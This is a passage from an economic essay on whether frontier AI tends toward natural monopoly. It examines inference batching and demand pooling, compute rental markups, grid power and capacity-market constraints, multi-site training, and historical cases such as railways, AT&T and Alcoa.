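Most of the best open-weight models are now mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many component networks, or experts. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. This saves arithmetic but makes batching harder, because two users' tokens often need different experts and so can't share the work of reading them from memory. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (Mazurek and Schreiber, 2025) explains that an operator therefore needs significantly more users to achieve the same economy of scale. Yuan and Long put the increase at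 32-fold for DeepSeek-R1, which uses 8 of its 256 main experts at a time.

Operators deal with this by spreading the experts over many chips, so each chip holds only a few and receives requests for them from thousands of users. Yuan and Long calculate that DeepSeek-R1 costs about $21 per million tokens on an 8-chip server and $0.26 on a 96-chip cluster. They conclude that only operators "with hyperscale demand" can afford to run such models efficiently.

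The eightyfold difference exaggerates the economy of scale. Yuan and Long, whose paper argues for a rival kind of chip, assume that the small server has only 16 users, because more would slow down each user's text. They acknowledge that its cost falls to $9.41 with 100 users.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives a better comparison. An open-source team ran DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s for $0.20 per million output tokens. When the team split the chips into independent groups of 16, the chips produced about a fifth as many tokens, which implies a cost of about $1 per million. The model was therefore roughly five times cheaper to run on 96 chips than on 16.

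Much larger clusters do not seem to help. DeepSeek's system for generating text used 144 chips, and the LMSYS team came within 7 per cent of its speed per server with half as many chips. The LMSYS team also found that work becomes harder to spread evenly as servers are added, and every chip has to wait for the busiest one. Erdil finds that communication between chips eventually takes more time than additional chips save. In Erdil's model, the most efficient arrangement for five well-known language models, including GPT-4, uses between 7 and 100 chips.

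At Yuan and Long's prices, a 96-chip cluster costs about $4.2 million and can produce about 23 billion tokens a day. Many companies could afford one, although fewer have enough customers to use it fully. OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 18,000 such clusters. Its best models may be larger than DeepSeek's, and it has to run different models in different places. But even if each model needed 1,000 chips and OpenAI ran 50 separate copies, they would use only 3 per cent of its compute. A developer a tenth of OpenAI's size could fill its batches just as well.

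The know-how has spread too. LMSYS published all of its code. vLLM, another open-source project, offers similar methods and lists Meta, LinkedIn and the French developer Mistral among its users.

Batching also saves less as answers get longer. To continue a text, a model keeps a record in memory of everything written so far, and the chip has to read each user's record separately. *SnowballCost* (2026) gives a cost formula in which the cost of reading parameters falls as the batch grows, while the cost of reading these records grows with the square of the answer's length. For short answers, output rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous requests, but for answers of about 32,000 tokens, batching increased output only 19- to 23-fold, depending on the software. AI agents write a great deal, so their spread probably weakens the advantage of having more users.

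### Pooling uneven demand

An operator needs enough chips for its busiest moments, and many of them sit idle the rest of the time. An operator with many customers needs less spare capacity per customer, because their demand rarely peaks all at once.

Suppose a customer needs 100 chips on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the operator keeps enough chips to cover demand three standard deviations above the average. The operator needs 160 chips, a margin of 60 per cent over the average. If it serves four such customers whose demand varies independently, the average rises to 400 but the standard deviation only to 40, so it needs 520 chips, a margin of 30 per cent. The margin falls to 15 per cent with sixteen customers and 6 per cent with a hundred. Each fourfold increase in size halves the margin, so an operator that is already large gains little by growing.

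In practice, customers' demand is correlated because most people in one country work and sleep at similar times, so pooling a million Americans does not remove the daily peak. Combining different kinds of work helps more. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studied requests to Microsoft's data centres in three American regions. Demand from people waiting for an answer rose and fell each day, while demand for work that could wait, such as summarising documents overnight, was steady. In a simulation based on more than 10 million real requests over a week, the paper's system forecast demand, moved work between regions and ran less urgent jobs in quiet hours, which reduced chip-hours by up to 25 per cent.

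Alibaba saved more, because it offers many models that few people use. *Aegaeon* (2025), a paper on its chip-sharing system, reports that over 90 per cent of the models on its platform received less than 2 per cent of the requests. These models took up 17.7 per cent of the chips, because each had chips reserved for it. Alibaba let models take turns on the same chips, sometimes switching between one token and the next, and so cut the chips it needed for tens of models from 1,192 to 213.

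Savings of that size are available mainly to companies that host many unpopular models. A frontier developer has a few very popular models and can keep most of its chips busy without such techniques. It could also run its own research experiments during quiet hours, as could any other developer that does both research and inference.

### Renting, and how much a cost gap matters

Most of these economies go to the data centre's owner, which is often not the AI developer. Epoch AI reports that other companies own the vast majority of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (a newer company that specialises in AI), while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of its compute. Even technology giants rent some of their compute. Meta has signed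 deals with Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and passes some of it on to its own customers.

Renting lets a small developer use a large data centre. Google can build a gigawatt site, borrow cheaply to pay for it, fill it with its own chips and balance the demands of thousands of customers. A developer that rents a tenth of the site gets part of the benefit. If data centres had much stronger economies of scale than they seem to, there might be a few enormous cloud companies renting to a larger number of developers.

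The tenants pay for this, because the cloud company adds a profit margin. Erdil assumes that a third of the price of a large, long-term rental is markup. If so, a renter pays 50 per cent more for compute than an owner does. Custom chips, cheap loans or low electricity prices would each create a smaller gap. But the size of the markup is an assumption, and customers as large as OpenAI and Anthropic can probably negotiate a smaller one.

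The Cournot example, in which buyers spend $100 billion a year and each firm has a fixed cost of $5 billion, shows how large a gap in running costs rivals could survive. If firms have different running costs, a firm's market share, s, satisfies p(1 − s) = c, where p is the price and c is the firm's running cost per unit. After paying its running costs, the firm has s² × $100 billion left to cover its fixed cost. In the table, one leader has the lowest running costs and all its rivals have the same, higher costs.

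| Rivals' running costs | Firms that survive, including the leader | What each rival has left for its fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 4 | $6.3 billion |
| 15% higher | 4 | $5.0 billion |
| 50% higher | 3 | $6.3 billion |
| Twice as high | 2 | $11.1 billion |
| 3.5 times as high | 1 | $4.9 billion (not enough for a second firm) |

On these assumptions, an owner competing with two tenants could not drive either of them out, even if they paid the full 50 per cent more. To be the only firm left in the market, the leader would need running costs below about 30 per cent of its rivals', and nothing in the economics of data centres suggests a gap that wide between large operators. The leader would still earn much more than its rivals and could spend the difference on research, so a modest cost advantage could add to a lead in capability.

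If developers sold identical products and competed only on price, as in Bertrand's model, a much smaller cost gap would be enough. A leader with costs 15 per cent below everyone else's could set its price just under theirs and take every customer, provided it had enough chips to serve them all. But the companies most likely to compete this way are all far beyond the size at which batching and pooling stop lowering costs, and several can afford to design chips. One of them might have lower costs because it has better engineers or a better chip, but being the largest would save it little.

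Apart from cost, tenants face the risk that a cloud company will favour its own AI work over theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all have competing AI divisions. When chips are short, a cloud company has to choose between its tenants and its own researchers, and Epoch AI cites a report that Google has struggled to divide its compute between them. Long contracts give tenants some protection, but when one ends, a cloud company that wanted to be the only frontier developer could decline to renew it. The tenant would then need another supplier with enough spare capacity.

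## Getting power to a data centre

Spare capacity is scarce partly because companies can build data centres much faster than anyone can build the power supply for them. The other half of premise 3 is that larger operators obtain power more easily. If they do, one operator could gain a lead by switching its chips on sooner, even without lower costs.

### Why supply is fixed for years

To run its servers, a data centre on the grid needs power stations that can generate enough electricity when demand is highest, high-voltage transmission lines to carry it across the region, and a local connection (a substation, transformers and a line to the site).

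Connecting a large user or a new power station to the grid takes years. The grid operator first has to study how it would change the flow of power elsewhere, and applicants wait in a queue for the study and for any upgrades that follow. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* put the processing time for American requests above 200 MW at more than 55 months. Yet the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's satellite images and permit records. Rob Gramlich, a grid consultant quoted in Arshad's *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (2026), blames some of the delay on utilities losing the habit of building much during about 25 years when demand for power barely grew.

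The insurance broker Howden, whose analysis Arshad reports, finds that power to data centres has grown by 19 per cent a year since 2000, while American grid capacity has grown by 2 per cent a year. Data centres started from almost nothing, and in 2025 they took only about 5 per cent of grid capacity. At that size, growing by 19 per cent takes about 1 per cent of the grid, or about half of the capacity added each year. If both rates continued, data centre growth would use all the added capacity by about 2030.

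The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres worldwide to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That equals a steady draw of 114 GW, up from 55 GW in 2025. The November report behind this projection also counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, according to Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). Earlier in 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* concluded that shortages of grid connections, equipment and chips had made faster growth less likely in the next few years, despite booming investment.

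More than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting in grid connection queues around the world, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. This figure includes wind and solar farms and batteries as well as data centres. It overstates what companies will build, since a developer can apply in several places for a single project and keep whichever connection comes first.

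### How a capacity market prices scarcity

PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. PJM makes sure that it will have enough power stations by holding an auction:

1. It forecasts the highest demand in a future year and adds a reserve, so that a shortage should occur only once in ten years.
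2. Owners of power stations offer to be available that year. PJM counts each station at less than its full output, because machines fail and the wind drops.
3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and continues until it has enough. Every accepted station receives the price of the most expensive one.
4. Companies that sell electricity to the public pay for this and pass the cost on to their customers.

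When power stations are scarce, the price jumps, which should encourage investors to build more. PJM's price had already risen ninefold in 2024, as Energy Central's *PJM's fundamental market design and leadership in question* recounts. In the July 2026 auction, for the year from June 2028, it reached the regulators' limit of $325 per megawatt per day. The auction still left the region 6.8 GW short of its reliability requirement (PJM, 2026). PJM can probably meet demand with smaller reserves, but the risk of a shortage will be higher than it considers acceptable.

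High prices have not yet produced many new power stations. Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* reports that new and upgraded plants supplied only 525 MW of the 138,318 MW that PJM bought, down from 2,668 MW two auctions earlier. The price limit is one reason. Without it, the price would have been about $555 per megawatt-day, and PJM warns in its report on the auction that a limit can reduce investment. But an analyst at BNP Paribas, quoted by Power Magazine, doubts that even $555 would be enough on its own to get an efficient gas plant built at about $3,000 per kilowatt. That price works out at $203 per kilowatt a year, or 7 per cent of the construction cost, and the owner would have to earn the rest by selling electricity.

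Analysts disagree about how much of the scarcity data centres caused. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rebuilds PJM's model of supply and demand and estimates that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both could be right, because an error in the model costs more when supply is already tight. If *Full of Cold Air* is right, PJM could relieve part of the shortage by correcting the model, which takes much less time than building a power station.

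Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that in November 2026 the market monitor and state advocates for electricity customers asked PJM to delay its next capacity auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. Households would then stop paying to secure power for data centres, which would have to secure their own. That would favour companies able to finance a power station.

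### Who pays for new lines, and who objects

A utility usually charges a new customer for equipment that serves only that customer. It spreads the cost of wider upgrades over everyone's bills. Arshad describes a study in which Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University examined four American grids and found that data centres paid only 38 per cent of the infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025, or $3.12 billion out of $8.25 billion.

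Paying the whole bill would have cost the data centres another $5.1 billion. In Epoch AI's cost model, a single site with 1 GW of computing equipment costs more than that each year. AI companies as a group could therefore pay for the lines they need with little change to their plans. The same amount noticeably raises household electricity bills, and the costs fall hardest on poorer and rural customers.

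On 3 November 2026, voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In a survey that summer by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61 per cent of adults opposed new data centres in their area. Kathryn Burke, of the insurance firm Marsh, expects 50 to 60 per cent of projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules their developers are counting on.

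Local opposition makes it harder for a company to build one enormous site, because it can't easily win over an entire county with money. But a large company can try many places at once, and a site that already has its permits and power connection becomes more valuable when new ones are hard to get. Opposition may therefore protect the companies that built early more than it helps any one of them get ahead of the others.

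### What waiting costs

In Epoch AI's cost model, delays in getting power cost a data centre's owner far more than high power prices do, because the owner pays for servers and buildings whether or not they are running. A site with 1 GW of computing equipment can draw about 1.4 GW at peak, so it needs that much capacity in a market like PJM's.

| For 1 GW of computing equipment | Cost |
|---|---|
| A year's electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.59 billion |
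| A year's capacity at PJM's price limit (usually part of the electricity bill) | $0.17 billion |
| A year's capacity at PJM's price without the limit | $0.28 billion |
| One month with servers and buildings idle | $0.66 billion |
| One year with servers and buildings idle | $7.9 billion |

If the owner would otherwise lose $7.9 billion, it gains by paying up to $1.11 above the normal price for each of the 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours it uses in a year. The full price would then be about $1.20 per kilowatt-hour, or 14 times the normal price.

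An owner that expects the delay can order its servers later, so that only the buildings and their equipment stand idle, at a cost of about $1.6 billion a year. The most it should pay for power then falls to about 31 cents, still nearly four times the normal price. But these figures leave out the sales that an AI developer loses while it waits. Anthropic took in about $1.80 for every dollar it spent on compute in the first half of 2026, so a developer could lose more than the cost of the idle equipment.

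Most industries can't pay prices like these. An aluminium smelter competes largely on the cost of its electricity and would close long before the price reached $1.20. Every leading AI developer can pay them or has a landlord who can. A bidding war for power would therefore push out other industries before it pushed out a second or third AI developer.

### Building power stations on site

A company that can't get a grid connection soon enough can generate its own power. According to Epoch AI, gas turbines supplied hundreds of megawatts to the first stages of xAI's Colossus and Meta's Orion data centres. Epoch AI describes this kind of supply as a stopgap until the grid connection arrives. In October 2025, it knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid power.

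A site without a grid connection needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. The IEA calculates that on-site gas plants have to be 30 to 70 per cent larger than the demand they serve, so a site that draws 1.4 GW at peak would need 1.8 to 2.4 GW of generators. At $3,000 per kilowatt, these would cost $5.5 billion to $7.1 billion and add 14 to 19 per cent to the roughly $38 billion cost of building the rest of the site. If each month of earlier operation is worth $0.66 billion, the plant would pay for itself by starting the data centre eight to eleven months sooner. This estimate is cautious because it assumes that the plant is worth nothing once the grid connection arrives. The owner could keep it as a backup or sell its output.

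On-site generation looks attractive compared with a wait of 55 months, but turbines have become scarce too. Orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and the IEA is not sure that on-site plants are any faster when many data centres want them at once. It finds that only about a fifth of these projects in the United States have started clearing land or building. By 2030, it expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power to supply data centres, mostly in the United States. Howden estimates that American data centres would need about 110 GW of off-grid power to keep their share of grid capacity at 5 per cent. Howden considers this unlikely, and on the IEA's forecast they will fall far short, so they will have to take a larger share of the grid or grow more slowly.

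Nuclear power requires even longer commitments. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania so that its owner, Constellation, would reopen it. PJM has begun matching large users with companies willing to build power stations under contracts that often last ten years or more. A supplier will sign such a contract only with a customer it expects to stay in business that long.

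The best argument that size helps a company get power is that utilities, according to Epoch AI, worry that a newer company such as OpenAI could go bankrupt and leave them with lines nobody needs. This is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger partners to build their data centres. But Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta can all sign 20-year contracts, so several companies share the advantage.

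### Which applicants the rules favour

Utilities have traditionally handled connection requests roughly in order of arrival. This favours whoever applied first, which may be a small property company that correctly guessed where data centres would be built. It also encourages applicants to reserve more capacity than they need. Regulators are now changing the rules to discourage speculation and reward applicants that put less strain on the grid.

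On 18 June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power lines in the United States, issued orders to six regional grid operators. The orders concern users above 50 MW that connect to the high-voltage network (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). According to T&D World's *FERC Orders “Aggressive Targeted Action” to Speed Power to Support Data Centers*, the grid operators must consider how to stop data centres from shifting costs to other customers, how to treat sites that share a location with a power station, and what service to offer users that can cut their demand. American Action Forum's *FERC data center orders accelerate grid connection* notes that a single national rule would probably have taken two to five years.

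FERC had already ordered PJM, in December 2025, to let a data centre beside a power station pay for grid service according to what it actually draws from the grid, as Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains. This makes on-site power cheaper for whoever can finance it. PJM's own plan goes further and would give a faster connection to a new data centre that brings new generation. One that doesn't could still connect sooner than usual if it agreed to cut its use when the grid is under strain.

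Texas runs most of its grid outside FERC's control and has its own law for users of 75 MW or more. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires them to pay at least $100,000 for a connection study and to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. New sites must also be able to cut their power use in an emergency. The minimum fee may deter a speculator with no customers, but it is negligible next to the cost of a frontier data centre.

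Some utilities ask for a more serious commitment. Since 2025, AEP Ohio has required new data centres above 25 MW to pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they request for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Google can easily make such a promise, but a startup that may not exist in 12 years will struggle to. But minimum payments make it expensive to hoard power. A dominant company that reserved 10 GW just to keep it from rivals would have to pay for most of it every year, and do the same in many grids.

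Independent builders also make hoarding harder. Crusoe, for example, developed OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and is building a 1.8 GW site in Wyoming that it says can grow to 10 GW. Companies like this find land and power, then rent to AI developers. They have no frontier model to protect, so they have little reason to turn away a good customer.

Data centre developers depend on the local utility, which normally has no competitor. In August 2026, Utility Dive reported that PowerHouse Hillwood, an independent builder, had accused the utility ComEd of using monopoly power to block a data centre in Illinois. Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, was in a dispute at the same time over the terms for its planned data centres in Wisconsin, so wealth evidently doesn't guarantee a quick agreement.

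### Spare power for most of the year

Engineers build grids for the few hours when demand is highest, so much of the equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. According to Epoch AI's account, Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University found in 2025 that the existing American grid could supply 76 GW of new data centres if these throttled their chips for about 22 hours a year. That is more than twice the roughly 30 GW of AI data centre capacity that Epoch AI estimates existed worldwide at the end of 2025.

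Even shutting down a 1 GW site completely for those 22 hours would waste only about $21 million of its $8.5 billion annual cost, while waiting a year for a connection would waste $7.9 billion. The IEA thinks that with more flexible connections and better grid technology, operators could connect up to 1,600 GW of the queued projects in the near term.

Spare generation is not always where a developer wants to build, and local lines may still be full. A grid operator also has to trust that the data centre will cut its demand on the coldest evening of the year. Data centres already make winter riskier for PJM because they run day and night, which brings the winter peak closer to the summer one.

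Most AI developers could use this arrangement. A training run can pause for a few hours, but customers' requests need prompt answers. A company with data centres in several regions can send those requests to another site, which gives larger fleets some advantage. A smaller developer can install batteries or backup generators, or run its research at the flexible site and rent capacity elsewhere for its customers.

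### Training one model at several sites

Owning a big site would be a greater advantage if a frontier training run had to happen in one place. Few locations can supply several gigawatts. John Ketchum, the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said in 2024 that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would take some work. Epoch AI therefore examined whether a developer could split a 10 GW run among 23 sites, each next to an American gas plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare.

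In the simplest method, every site holds a copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training text. The sites then combine their results, update the model and start the next batch. The chips may have to wait while data travels between sites, so the exchange has to be short compared with the computation:

1. The imagined run uses 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which means about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, each one can take about 4.8 seconds.
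2. A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 km of optical fibre that joins the sites.
3. The model has 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the sites have to exchange about 1.15 quadrillion bits per update, which takes 0.19 seconds over a link that carries 6 quadrillion bits a second.
4. The exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds, less than 5 per cent of the time for each update. At worst, the run would last about five days longer.

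A link of this size would carry 30 times as much data as a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost only $410 million. The servers would cost about $150 billion. Distance adds very little to the delay or the cost. The harder problems are getting permits in many states, keeping 23 sites working together and dealing with more equipment failures.

Newer methods need far less bandwidth. In one called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the accumulated change. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares DiLoCo with the ordinary method for a model with 5 billion parameters, trained at two data centres with one second of computation per step. To keep the chips busy 90 per cent of the time, the ordinary method needed 183 gigabits a second between the sites, while DiLoCo needed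 3, or 0.75 with compression.

The same method also worked for a 12-billion-parameter model trained across sites in four American regions, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The links between sites carried only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, but the model did as well on standard benchmarks as one trained in a single data centre. Training could continue when some machines failed, and sites could use different generations of chips.

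These results are encouraging, but the models were thousands of times smaller than the one in Epoch AI's example, and a method that doesn't reduce quality at 12 billion parameters might do so at frontier scale. There is some evidence from larger models. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data centre buildings, and in 2025 Nvidia tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 km apart. Microsoft is planning a network of distant sites for the same purpose. Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread out than the training in Epoch AI's example, because much of the work consists of separate attempts at tasks.

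Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can find enough power for one, and to combine sites mainly for runs above 10 GW. Even so, the option of combining sites weakens the advantage of owning an exceptionally large one. A developer that can't get 3 GW in one place could rent six sites of 500 MW, perhaps from different owners, though it would still need the same total power.

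Training over the ordinary internet, on computers that many people contribute, would disperse AI much further. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, such projects are growing about twentyfold a year and could technically train a frontier model, but are unlikely to gather enough compute to do so this decade. A typical home connection uploads only about 60 megabits a second, so these projects depend even more on methods like DiLoCo.

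### Whether power is really the bottleneck

In December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and two colleagues at Epoch AI published *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, which argues that power is less of a bottleneck for AI than people think. The pace of construction gives their argument some support. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Companies could hardly have built that quickly if they had all had to wait 55 months in a queue.

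A company that can profitably pay several times the normal price for electricity to avoid delay also has many options that other customers don't, from buying generators to paying a factory to use less. However, companies have finished only the sites where they found power, so how quickly they built those sites is weak evidence about the projects still waiting. OpenAI's Stargate programme is due to exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was operating in April 2026. The shortage probably delays many individual projects by months or years without stopping the industry's growth.

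If Ho and colleagues are right, rivals can get enough power too, so larger operators gain little from better access to it. If they are wrong, the shortage also limits the leader, which needs the most power. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. If OpenAI's capacity tripled in each of the next three years, as it did in 2025, it would need about 51 GW, roughly the projected capacity of all 93 AI factories in the IEA's count. A rival with a tenth of that capacity would need about 5 GW, which five sites of the size Ketchum considered readily available could supply.

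## What happened in earlier infrastructure industries

A smaller rival that can get enough power still has to survive as a business. Economic theory allows for one survivor or several, so this section looks at older industries with similar costs. Railways, electricity, telephones, aluminium and advanced chips all needed very expensive equipment, and in each a large firm could, at least for a time, produce more cheaply than a small one.

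The five are not a fair sample of industries with high fixed costs, since economists study them partly because they became so concentrated. If anything, the choice of cases favours the argument from scale. Goldstein and Salib mention airlines as a business that looks like a natural monopoly but turned out not to be one.

### Railways

Much of a railway's cost is sunk in land, bridges and track, so two lines between the same cities can easily fall into a price war. By the 1870s several lines linked Chicago with the Atlantic coast, and their owners repeatedly agreed on prices and then undercut one another. One newcomer, the West Shore, built a line up the Hudson valley, across the river from the New York Central. It went bankrupt in 1884, within about a year of opening, and the New York Central leased it in 1885.

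Bankruptcy alone didn't end railway price wars, because the track remained and a new owner could start cutting prices again. Mergers worked better. After the financial panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of US track went into receivership, and bankers reorganised many of them into large regional systems. But the law limited consolidation. In 1904 the Supreme Court ordered the dissolution of Northern Securities, a holding company that had combined two parallel railways across the northern states.

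Trucks did more than any rival railway to weaken these systems. A textbook that Goldstein and Salib quote dates the change to the 1920s, about 70 years after the first railways from the east reached Chicago. But Congress kept tight control of railway prices until the Staggers Act of 1980.

Railways merged again once they had more freedom. *Subadditivity Tests for Network Separation Using a Generalized McFadden Cost Function* (Ivaldi and McCullough, 2001) reports that the number of large American freight railways fell from 38 to eight after the Staggers Act. The amount of freight stayed fairly constant and prices fell overall, so the remaining railways apparently did not use their position to charge more across the board.

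Ivaldi and McCullough also tested whether costs explain the mergers. Using data for 1978 to 1997, they divided an actual railway's output between two hypothetical firms in many ways and compared the costs. If the two firms together had no more fixed costs than the original, the single railway was cheaper in 69 per cent of 27,776 comparisons. If splitting the railway raised fixed costs by a third, the single railway was cheaper in 99 per cent.

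These figures are strong evidence that splitting up an existing railway would be wasteful. Ivaldi and McCullough warn that they do not show that one railway should serve the whole country, because the estimates hold the size of each network constant. A railway in Florida saves little by owning track in Oregon. This probably explains how costs could favour a single firm on each route while eight large firms survived nationally.

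### Electricity

Samuel Insull, who took over the Chicago Edison company in 1892, made the best-known case for a single electricity supplier. He argued that pooling customers whose demand peaks at different times lowers costs, as it also does for cloud companies. Suppose offices need 100 MW at midday, trams 100 MW at rush hour and homes 100 MW in the evening, and each group needs 30 MW at other times. Three separate suppliers would have to build 300 MW of generators in total. A single supplier would need only 160 MW, and its generators would earn money for more of the day.

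Insull bought competitors in Chicago and, from 1898, argued that states should regulate the price of electricity and protect suppliers from competition in return. New York and Wisconsin set up commissions to do this in 1907, and most other states followed. Many utilities also held an exclusive franchise, the legal right to be the only supplier in an area. This makes the later record harder to interpret, because where the law forbade competitors, a monopoly is weak evidence that they could not have survived.

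For the first half of the twentieth century, larger power stations generated each unit of electricity much more cheaply. In *Economies of Scale in U.S. Electric Power Generation*, Christensen and Greene (1976) tested whether this was still true by comparing the costs of American generating companies of different sizes in 1955 and 1970. In 1955, nearly all of them could have cut their average cost by growing. By 1970, most electricity came from firms already large enough that further growth would have saved them almost nothing. They concluded that efficient generation did not require a small number of extremely large firms. Bernstein and Parmeter (2019) repeated the analysis with several other statistical methods and found that the advantage of size had declined between 1955 and 1996.

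Economies of scale in electricity generation still existed in 1970, but demand had grown so much that many companies were large enough to benefit from them fully. American law responded slowly. Congress opened generation to some independent producers in 1978, but federal regulators did not order utilities in general to carry competitors' power over their lines until 1996. Many companies now sell into markets such as PJM's.

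The wires remained a monopoly because a second set of poles along the same street would cost nearly as much as the first and carry half the power. But the saving comes from density. A distribution company's average cost falls when it sells more electricity on streets it already serves, and hardly falls when it takes over the next city. The United States therefore has about 3,000 electric utilities, even though almost every household is served by only one set of wires.

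### Telephones

After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of companies and cooperatives entered the telephone business. By 1907 they ran nearly half of America's telephones. Many towns had two systems that did not connect, so a shopkeeper who wanted to reach everyone had to pay for two telephones. Bell's company, AT&T, bought competitors and refused many of them access to its long-distance lines. It also campaigned for a single regulated system.

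The government changed its position on telephone mergers. In 1913 AT&T promised to connect independent companies to its long-distance network and to stop buying its direct competitors. In 1921 Congress made it easier for competing local companies to merge, and towns with two telephone systems soon became rare. For the next half-century AT&T served about four fifths of American telephones, and independent companies served the rest in their own territories.

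Microwave radio, which carries calls between towers without a continuous line of wire, made long-distance service competitive again. In 1969 regulators let a small company called MCI open a microwave route between Chicago and St Louis. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and under the settlement AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984.

AT&T argued in court that it was a natural monopoly. The economists Evans and Heckman (1984), in *A Test for Subadditivity of the Cost Function*, tested this for the government:

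1. They fitted a formula for AT&T's costs to yearly data from 1947 to 1977. Costs depended on the volume of local and long-distance calls, the prices of capital, labour and materials, and the state of technology.
2. For each year they divided AT&T's calls between two hypothetical firms in various ways and used the formula to estimate what each firm would spend.
3. If any division cost less than the single company had, AT&T could not be a natural monopoly at that level of output.

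The economists found cheaper divisions and rejected AT&T's claim. Failing to find one would have proved little, because they tried only some of the possible divisions.

Critics soon got the opposite answer from the same data. Charnes, Cooper and Sueyoshi (1988), in *More on Breaking Up Bell*, used the same formula but fitted it with a method from operations research, and found that a split would have raised costs in all 20 years they examined. Evans and Heckman replied that the assumptions behind the estimates mattered more than the fitting method, and published results from several versions, which varied enormously.

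| Version of the test, for 1977 | Largest saving from two firms instead of one |
|---|---|
| Evans and Heckman, with data errors corrected | 52% |
| Charnes and colleagues | −74% (a loss) |
| A regression on total cost alone | −576% (a loss) |
| The same regression, allowing for errors that persist from year to year | 67% |

A loss of 576 per cent means that two companies would have spent nearly seven times as much as one. A single statistical correction turns that loss into a large saving. Evans and Heckman called the data fragile because they had 31 yearly observations to estimate 21 numbers from. Ivaldi and McCullough describe two later studies that also disagreed. One contradicted Evans and Heckman using the same data with a different formula, and the other supported them using new data.

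The break-up of AT&T is poor evidence for or against natural monopoly. It also suggests that fitting a cost formula will not settle whether AI is a natural monopoly. AI developers have sold large models for only a few years, publish much less about their costs than AT&T did, and use technology that changes faster. Evidence about particular mechanisms, such as how soon batching stops lowering costs, is more useful.

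### Aluminium and cheap power

Aluminium is the closest precedent for dominance through energy. Smelters need so much electricity to separate the metal from its ore that cheap hydropower was usually their best source. The history comes mainly from *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Alcoa.

Alcoa began with a legal monopoly. It owned the patent on the basic smelting process until 1906 and had exclusive rights to an important improvement until 1909. From at least 1895 it also bought hydropower under contracts, and at least three of these barred the power company from supplying anyone else who wanted to make aluminium. Agreements with foreign producers limited imports. The government sued in 1912, and a consent decree cancelled several of these restrictions. Alcoa did not disclose some of its other exclusive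 power contracts at the time, and later said it had forgotten them.

No competitor to Alcoa succeeded for nearly 30 years after 1912, which suggests that control of hydropower was not the main source of its dominance. The Southern Aluminum Company started a plant, but the venture was over by the end of 1914 and Alcoa bought what remained. Alcoa increased its production from less than 42 million pounds in 1912 to about 327 million in 1934.

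The appeals court attributed this to Alcoa's habit of building capacity before anyone else could. It saw no more effective way to exclude competitors than "to face every newcomer with new capacity already geared into a great organization". A newcomer would have had to build an expensive smelter to serve customers Alcoa was already prepared to supply. The court treated this practice as illegal monopolisation, even though it assumed Alcoa had done nothing dishonest since 1912.

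Alcoa's share of the aluminium market depended on how the market was defined. Its share of new aluminium, including imports, averaged over 90 per cent from 1934 to 1938. Counting recycled metal as competition reduced the share to about 64 per cent, and also excluding the metal Alcoa used in its own products reduced it to about 33 per cent. The court chose the highest figure because Alcoa had originally produced nearly all the recycled metal and could consider future recycling when deciding how much to produce.

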